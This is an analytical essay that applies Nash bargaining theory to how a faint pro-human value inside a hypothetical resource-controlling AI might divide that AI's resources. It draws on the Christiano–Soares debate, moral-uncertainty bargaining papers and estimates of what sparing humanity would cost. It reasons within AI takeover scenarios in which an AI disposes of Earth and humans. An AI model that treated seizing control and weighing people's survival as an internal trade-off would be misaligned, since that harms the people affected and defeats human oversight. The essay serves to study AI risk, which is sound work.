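# Disagreement points and bargaining power of a weak pro-human value inside an AI's mind

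## What would it mean for values inside one mind to bargain?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating when each would prefer a different division. Economists mostly apply it to buyers and sellers, or unions and firms. Some philosophers and AI researchers apply it inside a single mind, where the parties are the mind's own values and a decision is the settlement those values would reach. This bears on a worry about how much people would get if an advanced AI gained control of most of the world's resources, cared mainly about things that have nothing to do with people, and cared about people only very slightly.

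Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued about a version of this question in 2023. Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring that whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they actually want. He offered several loose measures of it, including how much of its resources an agent would spend on helping weak agents and how heavily it weighs that preference against its others. For an agent that can be pictured as an "economy of subagents", he also suggested measuring the proportion of subagents that are kind, either now or "pre-bargain", meaning before the subagents struck a deal with one another.

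He thought people collectively would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of the weak creatures around them, though cows get only a small part of that. A much smaller share might be enough for humans to survive an AI. If the AI devoted a billionth, he thought no humans would have to die. At a trillionth, survival might take a stranger form, such as the AI storing people's brain states and running them later. He read Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as 90 percent confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. That seemed to him very confident about a million-fold gap between AIs and the only kind of intelligent mind anyone has observed.

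Christiano's main reason for expecting some kindness was that minds are messy. If a mind has many preferences that are only loosely correlated, each is another chance for a kind one to appear. For illustration, if a mind had a trillion independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one was kind. Selection would be unlikely to remove such a small amount of kindness, because it would barely affect performance. Christiano did accept one opposing argument, that if developers keep training an already smart system on cases where kindness is a real disadvantage, the kindness will eventually disappear.

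Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would do it in the right way, because slight concern for weak creatures' preferences can take a huge number of forms, and he expected most of them to end with people dead or warped.

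The two of them mostly argued about whether the value would exist and what exactly it would be a value for. They said almost nothing about how it would bargain with the AI's other values. Christiano's figure for humans is the fraction of *resources* that kindness gets after people have settled their conflicts of value, but his argument from messiness yields a fraction of a mind's *preferences* before it has settled any. The two figures are comparable only if a value's share of resources after bargaining is roughly the same as its share of preferences before.

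The other side also jumps from a preference's share of an AI's values to its share of resources. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one among millions or billions, and that the AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on that preference. It then argues that even this would probably go badly. But one preference in a billion could get none of the universe, or a good deal more than a billionth of it.

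Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral theory is right) have several rules for this kind of problem, and they give very different answers. Say an agent has 99 percent credence in theory A and 1 percent in theory B. The theories disagree about how to spend a budget, and under each, every dollar spent its way adds the same value. Under the rule known as "my favourite theory", the agent follows A, so B gets nothing. Under "maximise expected choiceworthiness", the agent weights the value of each option by credence and takes the highest total. If the two theories' dollars count on the same scale, a dollar spent A's way scores 99 times as much as one spent B's way, so the whole budget again goes to A.

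A third rule splits the money in proportion to credence, so B gets 1 percent. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this intuitively attractive in many cases and note that real philanthropists already use something like it. But an intuition about donations is weak evidence about what an AI would do. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore a fourth rule, in which the agent decides as if its internal parts, each committed to a different theory, were bargaining with one another, so B's share depends on more than the agent's 1 percent credence in it.

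A slight liking for humans differs from a low credence, because an AI could be certain about what it values and still value people only a little. But the formal problem is the same, since in both cases an agent must reach one decision from several unequally weighted evaluations.

### Literal bargaining and "as if" bargaining

The words "as if" in Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's proposal mean that the agent's choices only have to match the ones a bargain would produce. Nothing inside the agent has to negotiate.

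In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo takes the idea more literally. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation, and he lets outside incentives affect both their bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements. He says these assumptions are "by no means obvious". Critics doubt that values are enough like agents to bargain this way, and that kindness would keep its content once a mind reflected on it. The weaker reading is enough to work out how a given bargain divides resources. Withholding cooperation or making threats seems to need a more literal one, because some part of the mind would have to be able to do these things.

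*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives a formal model of subagents inside a neural network. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, on the grounds that standard training pushes networks to maximise log probability. The whole network's distribution is found by raising each subagent's distribution to a weight, multiplying the results and rescaling the product. The weights sum to one.

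They then ask when every subagent does at least as well under the combined distribution as under its own. With only two possible outcomes and two subagents that disagree, no choice of weights makes one better off without making the other worse off. This suggests that some internal conflicts leave nothing to bargain over. With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can strictly gain under some arrangements. These results do not carry straight over to bargaining, because they measure each subagent's gain against how well it does under its own distribution. A bargainer's gain is measured against what it gets when talks fail, which may be much worse for a minor value.

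### The terms of a bargain

A *component* is a value or drive inside one mind, treated as if it were a party to a negotiation. Its *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher by that value's standard. Saying that a drive "wants" something is shorthand for this ranking and doesn't imply feelings or plans. Multiplying all of a drive's utilities by a million would not get it a better outcome under John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this invariance to rescaling among the properties that single out Nash's solution.

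The *feasible outcomes* are everything the mind could do with what it has. Theorists usually include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two plans, because the standard solutions require a set of achievable utilities with no gaps or dents. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible outcomes in which no component can gain unless another loses. Any other outcome is wasteful, so a sensible bargain ends somewhere on the frontier, but it is hard to say where.

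The answer depends first on the *disagreement point*, or fallback position, which is what each component gets if they reach no agreement. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives the textbook formulation, in which a bargaining problem consists only of the set of achievable utilities and the disagreement point. It describes the fallback as the parties' "outside options", as many authors do. Economists who study negotiation over time reserve that phrase for what a party gets by walking away for good, which can differ a lot from what it gets while the talks are stuck.

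*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers only the simple case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This assumption is natural for two traders who can each go home with their own goods, but much less natural for two drives that share one body and one budget.

The *surplus* is what agreement adds beyond the combined fallback positions. Suppose two people own a cottage that could earn 100 a month in rent. If they cannot agree on how to run it, one makes 30 a month from it and the other makes 10. Agreement adds 60 a month, and they are negotiating over how to split that 60.

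Nash's original rule multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks and selects the feasible outcome with the largest product. This treats the parties alike. A later generalisation first raises each gain to a power, called the party's *bargaining weight*. The weights sum to one, and a heavier weight pulls the outcome towards that party. Lee and colleagues' formula is similar, with weights as exponents in a product, but it does not subtract a fallback. The formula does not specify whether an AI's weights would come from how strongly training reinforced each drive or from somewhere else.

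Last, a component's *share* is the fraction of the mind's resources that goes where the component wants. The exchange between Christiano and Soares conflated weight and share. The share is an outcome of the bargain, and it depends on the fallback positions and the shapes of the utility functions as well as on the weight.

### A mind with one unit to spend

We can distinguish these quantities with a small example. A mind has two components and one unit of resources, which represents everything it will ever control. The *care drive* values the welfare of existing humans. The *main drive* combines everything else the mind values, and it wants the whole unit. We write x for the part of the unit that the mind spends on humans.

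- The main drive has weight 0.99 and utility 1 − x.
- The care drive has weight 0.01. In the linear version its utility is x, so each further bit of resources is as good as the last.
- In the satiable version the care drive's utility climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from nothing to a billionth, and stays at 1 after that.

The quantity to maximise is (M − m)^0.99 × (C − c)^0.01, where M and C are the two drives' utilities and m and c are their fallbacks.

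The figure of a billionth has some basis. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their brains, might mean giving up closer to a trillionth. These rough guesses assume a patient AI. If an AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay, it would have to give up correspondingly more to keep humans alive.

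Yudkowsky reaches a similar figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He calculates that leaving a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors would reduce an AI's income by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over. The comparison shows that an agent won't necessarily give something away just because the loss would be small, but it does not show what happens when part of the agent wants to give. The care drive represents that part.

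The weight of 0.01 is a round number and a generous one, ten thousand times Christiano's millionth. The example also generously assumes that the care drive is already aimed at the right thing, which Soares would reject. According to the book supplement, getting some humanlike values into an AI is not the same as loading human values in full with a low "weighting". If that is right, there may be no care drive to bargain, in which case the size of its share doesn't matter.

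Both versions of the care drive are needed because the shape of a value can matter as much as its weight, even in a mind that adds up its utilities and never bargains. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes described such a mind, though they thought it very unlikely. This AI assigns −1 to killing a living human, +10 to a star that humans get to use, and +1,000 to a star that it uses for its own ends. Killing all eight billion people would score −8 billion, so the AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid it. But it would not give people any stars beyond what keeping them alive requires, because it would lose 990 points on each one.

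The two versions have different Pareto frontiers. In the linear version, every split of the unit lies on the frontier. In the satiable version, only splits that give the care drive a billionth or less do, because giving it more takes from the main drive without benefiting the care drive. The proportional answer, a share equal to the care drive's weight, would give the satiable drive ten million times what it can use.

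The frontier alone does not determine whether the satiable drive gets its whole billionth, half of it or none, or where the linear drive ends up on its much longer frontier. Calculating these outcomes with the formula requires values for m and c, which are what each drive would get if the two failed to agree.

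## How do the fallback position and the bargaining weight determine a value's share?

Suppose for now that both fallbacks are zero, so that if the two drives failed to agree, the mind would do nothing that either of them wants. The formula then gives an answer directly, but that answer is open to doubt because multiplying the drives' gains together is an odd way to settle a conflict. Nash defended the method by listing some properties that a reasonable bargain between two parties should have and proving that only this rule has all of them.

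### Nash's axioms

There are four, in the modern way of listing them:

- *Efficiency*: the bargain lies on the Pareto frontier, with nothing wasted.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties could swap places without changing the problem, they gain equally. Nash described this as equality of bargaining skill.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which outcome the parties choose. Nash did not list this as a separate assumption. He built it into his account of utility, in which the numbers only record a party's preferences among outcomes and lotteries, so that many different sets of numbers record the same preferences.
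- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some outcomes become unavailable, but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists individual rationality as a fifth condition, meaning that neither party ends up with less than its fallback. He also states explicitly what the others assume, that the result depends only on the fallbacks and on what the parties could jointly achieve. Need, merit and past promises matter only if they change one of those.

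Economists have argued most about the fourth axiom. Nash argued that if two people would agree on a bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to agree in advance to rule out other bargains in that set. Critics reply that the lost options may have mattered to the balance of power. Suppose two equal parties are dividing 100, and then every split that gives the second party more than 50 becomes impossible. Under Nash's axiom they still split it 50–50, although the most the second party could get has halved. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, applies the axiom only when the parties' best achievable utilities are equal both before and after the change. This weaker version allows a family of rules that includes Nash's.

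To prove that the four axioms select the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback, we first set each party's utility to zero at its fallback, so that disagreement is the point (0, 0). By scale invariance, we can then rescale each utility so that the feasible outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1.

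So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. In the larger set, (1, 1) is the only outcome that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry. Going back to the original set removes only outcomes the parties didn't choose, so (1, 1) is still the solution.

### Weights and fallbacks

Symmetry is the axiom that most obviously doesn't fit a weak value. Without it, the remaining axioms lead to the weighted Nash product, in which the parties' weights can differ. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that these unequal rules are exactly the ones that arise from Nash's equal rule when the parties are replicated. A weight of 0.01 therefore makes the care drive equivalent to one of a hundred equally skilled bargainers, where the other ninety-nine are copies of the main drive. Multiplying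 all hundred gains together selects the same outcome as the weighted product for two.

This is close to Christiano's idea of measuring kindness by the proportion of subagents that are kind. In the weighted version, a value can't gain weight by splitting into several copies of itself. As Cotton-Barratt and Greaves point out, a component that splits in two also divides its weight between the halves, so the product stays the same.

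To find the care drive's share, write T for the total resources, w for the care drive's weight and x for the amount it gets, and let both utilities be linear. The quantity to maximise is (T − x − m)^(1−w) × (x − c)^w, where m and c are again the fallbacks of the main drive and the care drive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which peaks at the same x:

(1 − w) × log(T − x − m) + w × log(x − c)

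At the peak, moving a little more to the care drive adds exactly as much to one term as it takes from the other, so

w / (x − c) = (1 − w) / (T − x − m)

and solving for x gives

x = c + w × (T − m − c)

Each drive gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus proportional to its weight. In the cottage example, the fallbacks are 30 and 10 and the surplus is 60, so owners with equal weights end up with 60 and 40. If the second owner had a quarter of the total weight, that owner would get 10 + 15 = 25.

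For the mind with one unit to spend and both fallbacks at zero, the linear care drive gets 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so its share equals its weight. Both sides of the debate about slight kindness tended to treat a value's share of the resources as equal to its share of the mind. This is correct under fairly demanding conditions: utilities are linear, neither side gets anything without agreement, and the weights match whatever "share of the mind" means.

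The logarithms are also the reason the care drive gets anything. As its gain approaches zero, the logarithm of that gain falls without limit, so the first small amount of resources it receives raises the sum a lot, even when w is tiny.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves prove that when there are two basic options and each theory's fallback is the worst outcome it could get, the Nash solution gives each theory the same expected utility as a lottery that picks one theory, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and lets it decide everything. In the present example, the Nash solution guarantees humans 0.01 of the resources, and the lottery gives them a 1 percent chance of the whole unit and a 99 percent chance of nothing. If the care drive is linear, the two are equally good, which is odd because most people would much rather have the guaranteed share. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves count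 this against the Nash approach. They doubt that donors who like to split their money between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give it all to one. They think that either the donors' values are not really linear or splitting is not really better. For a value that concerns human survival, nonlinearity seems much more likely.

The fallbacks can change the share a lot. If the care drive would get 0.005 without agreement, its share rises to just under 0.015. If its fallback stays at zero but the main drive's is half the unit, the care drive's share falls to 0.005, and if the main drive's is 0.99, it falls to 0.0001. A change in the care drive's fallback affects its share 99 times as much as an equal change in the main drive's. But the main drive's fallback could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly the whole unit, so it may matter more in practice.

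A fallback can also be worse than getting nothing, if a breakdown would produce something that a drive actively dislikes. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves show when this lets a theory with very low credence determine the outcome completely, which they discuss as a form of fanaticism. The disagreement point has to be terrible for the favoured theory and only slightly bad for the other. In the example, if the care drive's fallback is zero, it gets everything only if the main drive's fallback is −99, meaning that the main drive ranks a breakdown 99 times as far below getting nothing as getting everything is above it. If the main drive's fallback is −1, the care drive's share only doubles, to 0.02. A bad fallback on the other side therefore can't easily make up for a small weight, at least for a drive that wants a large amount.

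### A faint value is not necessarily a weak one

Nash's bargaining solution is scale invariant, so a value that an AI holds only slightly doesn't get a smaller share merely because its utilities are small numbers. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack barter small items without money, and the solution picks the trade with the largest product of their gains. In that trade, Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because the two scales have no common unit. If we multiplied all of Jack's numbers by a thousand, the product for every possible trade would also be a thousand times larger, and the solution would still pick the same trade.

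In the same way, we could divide every number in the care drive's utility function by a trillion and its share would still be 0.01. So an AI's concern for people does not get a smaller share merely because it is very faint compared with the AI's other drives. A value does badly in this kind of bargain because it has a small weight, a poor fallback (or an opponent with a good one), or a utility function with an unhelpful shape. Faintness could still reduce a value's share by lowering its weight, if whatever sets the weights responds to how strongly the mind holds each value.

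Scale invariance may be too strong an axiom. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes two people dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them. The chips then become worth two cents each to one of the players. If both players' preferences are linear in money, scale invariance requires them to divide the chips exactly as before. The usual argument for the axiom is that the choice of units shouldn't matter, but that argument doesn't cover this case, because the stakes really did go up for one player.

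Nakamura also thinks that scale invariance becomes questionable when there is already a common standard for measuring everyone's welfare. An AI might have such a standard if its training left it with a single internal scale on which it scores everything. How much satisfying the care drive adds on that scale would then be a real fact about the AI, and the AI might add up the scores. In that case the linear care drive would get nothing, just as the less credible theory does under "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Nakamura notes that choosing the highest total utility satisfies every axiom on his list except scale invariance. Whether a linear minor value gets a hundredth of everything or nothing can therefore depend on this one axiom.

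### The shape of a utility function

Taking the square root of a utility function is different from multiplying it by a number, because it changes which lotteries a drive prefers. Suppose the care drive's utility is x^a, with a between 0 and 1, so that each further bit of resources adds less than the last. If the main drive is still linear and both fallbacks are zero, the mind maximises (1 − x)^(1−w) × x^(aw). The exponent a acts as a discount on the care drive's weight, and the care drive gets

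x = aw / (aw + 1 − w)

With equal weights and a = 0.5, the care drive gets one third, whereas a linear care drive would get half. With the example's weight of 0.01, the same curve cuts the care drive's share to about 0.005. Curvature in the main drive's utility raises that share. If the main drive's utility were the square root of what it gets, a linear care drive with weight 0.01 would get almost 0.02.

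Economists usually describe this as an effect of risk aversion, since a party with utility x^0.5 prefers a guaranteed half to an even chance of all or nothing. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the classic theorem, published by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981, that a party gets a better deal when a more risk-averse opponent replaces its current one. They also give a more precise test. A tough bargainer is one whose utility has a high elasticity at the point of agreement, meaning that a 1 percent larger share would raise its utility by a large percentage. The utility x^*a* has elasticity *a* everywhere, which is why *a* acts as a discount.

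They also show that the theorem is fragile. A bargainer that is more risk-averse than another over nearly the whole range of outcomes can still be tougher if the exceptions are at the very bottom, near breakdown. Under Nash's solution, a bargainer's weakness comes from its aversion to risks that involve outcomes worse than the prospective deal. This suggests that a care drive's bargaining strength depends on how it compares human extinction with a small reserve for humans, and hardly at all on how it compares one galaxy with ten.

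The disadvantage of risk aversion can also disappear or reverse. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982), the agreements can be gambles that might leave one party worse off than if the talks had failed. A risk-averse party will accept such a gamble only on better terms, so its caution can improve its bargaining position. An AI's plans might well involve such gambles, for example if it wanted to rebuild the Earth's surface in a way that humans would probably, but not certainly, survive.

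Splitting the negotiation into stages does not seem to remove a cautious party's disadvantage. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* studies bargaining over several rounds, each covering only part of the money and starting from what the earlier rounds settled. In this setup, the more risk-averse of two players still gets no more than half of the total.

It isn't obvious why risk should matter when the final division is certain. Volij and Winter report one explanation from the economist Alvin Roth, that each party fears the talks will collapse because it is unsure what the other will do, but they object that the probability of collapse appears nowhere in Nash's model. They also try a different theory of choice under risk, in which disliking risk doesn't make extra money less valuable, and find that when both parties are risk-averse, greater risk aversion doesn't change the division. Roth's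 explanation seems even less natural for two drives in one mind, which may have full information about each other. But a drive's utility can also flatten out simply because the drive is mostly satisfied, and then a lower share is less of a loss.

### A value that needs very little

The satiable care drive is the limiting case. It is fully satisfied by a share k, which the earlier example set at a billionth. In Rausser and Simon's terms, its elasticity is 1 below k, the same as a linear drive's, and 0 above k, so it has full bargaining strength until its share reaches k and none after that.

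With both fallbacks at zero, the solution follows from the linear case. While the care drive's share x is below k, the share that fully satisfies it, its utility is a linear drive's utility divided by k, and by scale invariance the division doesn't change the solution. The Nash product therefore rises until x reaches the drive's weight w, unless x reaches k first. Shares above k are off the Pareto frontier, so the care drive gets the smaller of k and w, which fully satisfies it if w exceeds k.

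Yudkowsky's sunlight figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* is a little less than a billionth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 million metres on a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres, so it covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere. If k is this fraction, a care drive with weight 0.01 gets that share and is completely satisfied. Its weight is more than twenty million times what it needs, and even a weight of a billionth would be enough.

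In the comparison with Arnault's $77, Yudkowsky granted that a rich man can spend the money if he wants to, but said that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. Nash's rule is one way to quantify how strong that desire would have to be. If the fallbacks are zero, a very weak desire would be enough, though it would have to be of the right kind.

The figure for k could be too low, because it counts only sunlight and leaves out what an AI might lose by delaying or rerouting its expansion. It could also be too high, since it is a fraction of one star's output and an AI that reached many stars would give up a smaller fraction of its total. Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, would keep everyone's body going. If k were that small, a weight of a trillionth would be plenty,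 but people would presumably have to live without most of the natural world.

A satiable drive does well for the same reason a small creditor can do well in a bankruptcy. *The Bankruptcy Problem* (Dagan and Volij, 1993) treats the division of a bankrupt estate as a bargaining problem and recovers some old division rules from the standard bargaining solutions. Suppose an estate of 100 faces claims of 10, 60 and 90, nobody gets anything without agreement, and all three creditors have equal weight. If no creditor can receive more than their claim, the Nash product is largest when they get 10, 45 and 45. The smallest creditor is paid in full because their claim is less than a third of the estate.

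In an example from Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, compromise involves a much larger loss. Two theories each assign a utility of 1 to their own top option, 0 to the other's, and 0.7 to a third option. The Nash solution picks the third option outright whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. This option gives each theory 0.3 less than its top option, so the weaker theory again gets the whole compromise once its weight is at least as large as that loss.

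Adding up weighted utilities would lead to almost the same threshold for the satiable drive, if both utilities run from 0 to 1. But when the weight is below k, the sum gives the care drive nothing, while the Nash product gives it a share equal to its weight.

The satiable drive's utility rises linearly up to k, so half the sunlight counts as half as good as all of it, but half the sunlight might leave nobody alive. Suppose instead that any amount less than k is worthless to the care drive. The mind could still use a lottery, and the best one gives humans the full k with probability w/k and otherwise nothing. At a weight of a trillionth and Yudkowsky's figure for k, humans would have about one chance in 450 of being spared. If the weight is above k, this assumption makes no difference, and the care drive still gets k for certain.

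All these results for the satiable drive assume that neither side gets anything without agreement. If the main drive would still get m without agreement and the care drive would get nothing, the care drive's share is the smaller of k and w × (1 − m), where 1 − m is what the main drive stands to lose without agreement. The table shows how large that loss has to be, as a fraction of the whole unit, before the satiable drive gets all it wants. The first two columns of shares assume both fallbacks are zero.

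| Care drive's weight | Share if linear | Share if satiable | Loss to the main drive needed to satisfy the satiable drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000000045 |
| a millionth | a millionth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00045 |
| a billionth | a billionth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.45 |
| a trillionth | a trillionth | a trillionth | 450 |

A care drive with a weight of 0.01 has enough leverage if the main drive would lose just one part in about 22 million of what it could otherwise have when they fail to agree. At a weight of a billionth, the main drive would have to lose nearly half, and at a trillionth it would have to end up far worse off than if it got nothing. If the main drive would get the whole unit even without an agreement, there is no surplus to divide, and under this rule the care drive gets nothing whatever its weight.

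## What happens inside a mind if its values fail to agree?

When a union and a firm fail to agree, the result is usually a strike, and both sides can work out what they would lose. It is much less clear what would happen if two drives in one mind failed to agree, because they share a body and a budget.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves faced this problem when they modeled moral theories as bargaining with each other, and found no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They therefore let the theorist choose the disagreement point, and they judge each choice by whether the resulting theory gives sensible advice. This is a reasonable way to work out how people should decide, but it is less useful for predicting what an AI would do, because an AI won't have a particular fallback just because that fallback leads to sensible advice.

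### Candidates from moral philosophy

They suggest several fallbacks:

- *Worst point*: each component gets the outcome it ranks lowest. The theorist can look for this outcome among all the options or only among those on the Pareto frontier. The combination may be impossible in practice, since one option is rarely the worst for everybody.
- *Random dictator*: a weighted lottery settles which component gets its way on everything.
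- *Doing nothing*, or doing whatever is best apart from moral considerations.

For a linear care drive with a weight of 0.01, these disagreement points mostly give the same result. If disagreement paralyses the mind and both drives get nothing, the care drive's share is 0.01. The worst point gives the same share, since each drive's worst outcome is getting nothing. Under the random dictator, the expected shares are 0.99 for the main drive and 0.01 for the care drive. These add up to the whole unit, so there is no surplus to divide and the care drive still gets 0.01. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's Proposition 1, which is about two basic options, generalises this match between the worst-point bargain and the random dictator.

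The match depends on linear utilities, as Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He describes a donor with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. If both theories are linear, global health gets 60 percent of the money whether the fallback is the worst point or the random dictator. If the health theory's utility is instead the square root of the fraction it gets, it receives about 43 percent with the worst point and about 50 percent with the random dictator, because under a risk-averse utility function a smaller certain share can be better than a gamble.

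The differences are much larger for the satiable care drive, which needs only a tiny share k, around a billionth. It gets all of k if the fallback is paralysis or the worst point among all options. But the main drive gets at least 1 − k everywhere on the Pareto frontier. If the fallback is the worst point on the frontier, the main drive is therefore guaranteed 1 − k, and the two drives bargain only over the remaining k, of which the care drive gets a hundredth.

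The random dictator also leaves the care drive 1 percent satisfied. The main drive wins the lottery 99 times in 100 and spends nothing on humans. When the care drive wins, it takes k for humans and, we can assume for now, leaves the rest to the main drive. No agreement would make both drives better off than this. The care drive gets either a hundredth of k or a 1 percent chance of all of k, and if people cannot survive on less than k, only the 1 percent chance could save them.

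This result depends heavily on the assumption about the leftovers. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves note that the random dictator point is not well defined when a theory is indifferent between several top options, and a satisfied care drive is indifferent to what happens to nearly all the resources. If it left the rest idle, the main drive would get nothing whenever it lost the lottery. The main drive's fallback would then be 0.99, so it would have 0.01 to gain from an agreement. A hundredth of that gain is far more than k, so the care drive would be fully satisfied for certain.

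There is a principled reason to look for the worst point only on the frontier, though doing so puts the satiable drive at a disadvantage. In one of Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only that of humans. He receives applications for cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, and a campaign against a disease that harms people and some animals. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with random chemicals to look for a migraine treatment. The rat project is terrible on the all-species theory and no better than the leaflets on the humans-only theory, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the others.

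If the fallback is the worst of all the options, adding an option that isn't chosen can change which one is. With equal credences and the scores in the example, the Nash solution picks the disease campaign from the three applications. Adding the rat project gives the all-species theory a much worse fallback, so the solution switches to cash transfers, which that theory likes less. Using only options on the frontier to set the fallback prevents this. Some versions of "maximise expected choiceworthiness" put theories on a common scale by comparing how widely their scores range over the options. They have the same problem, so replacing bargaining with one of them would not solve it.

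### A budget for each value

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a fallback that Cotton-Barratt and Greaves did not consider. They imagine moral theories as traders in a market, where each owns a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in it. If the theories cannot agree, each spends its own share as it likes. They justify this by analogy with property rights, since people who fail to make a deal still keep what they own.

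Under this rule, the agent splits resources between theories in proportion to its credence in each, unless a trade would be better by the standards of both. In one case, a donor is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she splits her money evenly between the theories, half funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, and the two cancel out, which is worth zero under both theories. Spending everything on mosquito nets would be worth 3 under each theory, so the bargain is to fund only nets.

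A linear care drive with a weight of 0.01 would control a hundredth of the mind's resources and have nothing to trade, so its share would stay at 0.01. The satiable drive would be completely satisfied after spending k on humans. Nearly all of its budget would be left over and could go to the main drive without making the satiable drive any less satisfied.

Kaczmarek and colleagues then use Nash's original rule with equal weights, since credence has already determined the budgets. This could help a minor value a lot. Suppose our two linear drives waste a tenth of everything when they act separately, so that their fallbacks are 0.891 and 0.009. If they share the savings from cooperation equally, the care drive gets 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059, compared with 0.01 under the weighted rule.

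For choices that cannot be split, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket instead of a budget. The theories can make deals before the draw. In their example, a rescuer can save 10 giraffes, save 20 canaries, or leave two flooding mineshafts alone, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She is divided evenly between a theory that counts all the animals the same and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries has an expected score of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Leaving the shafts alone scores 18 and 9, so it is better than the toss under both theories.

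Whether to dismantle the Earth may be more like this kind of choice than like dividing a budget. If the mind treated it as a separate yes-or-no question, the care drive would have a 1 percent chance of saving the Earth and nothing to trade for better odds. People disagree sharply about whether it is acceptable to leave a grave decision to chance, so Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a version without randomising. In that version, the agent takes whichever option was most likely to win the lottery, and humans would get nothing.

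### One large bargain or many small ones

Treating the Earth as a separate question is an important choice. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call this the problem of small worlds, and illustrate it with Jenny, an agent who faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person, and much more strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless, and much more strongly opposes killing.

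If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin each time. With the scores Cotton-Barratt and Greaves assign, tossing coins has an expected value of zero under both theories. If the theories bargain over the two decisions together, each concedes the decision that matters less to it. Jenny kills nobody and funds extinction prevention, and the outcome scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories.

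The satiable care drive is in a similar position, with much more at stake. Suppose a mind bargains over the Earth's sunlight alone, and both drives get none of it if they disagree. Each wants all of it, so the care drive gets a hundredth. If the mind bargains over everything it will ever control, the care drive gets all of the Earth's sunlight, because it can give up its claim to everything else in exchange. A mind that settled each question as it arose would probably divide the Earth's sunlight long before it reached other stars. The care drive could then lose the only thing it wanted before it had a chance to trade.

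In their 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness for two main reasons. Bargaining's results depend on how the theorist divides up the decisions, and the Nash solution treats splitting a donation and tossing a weighted coin for all of it as equally good. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

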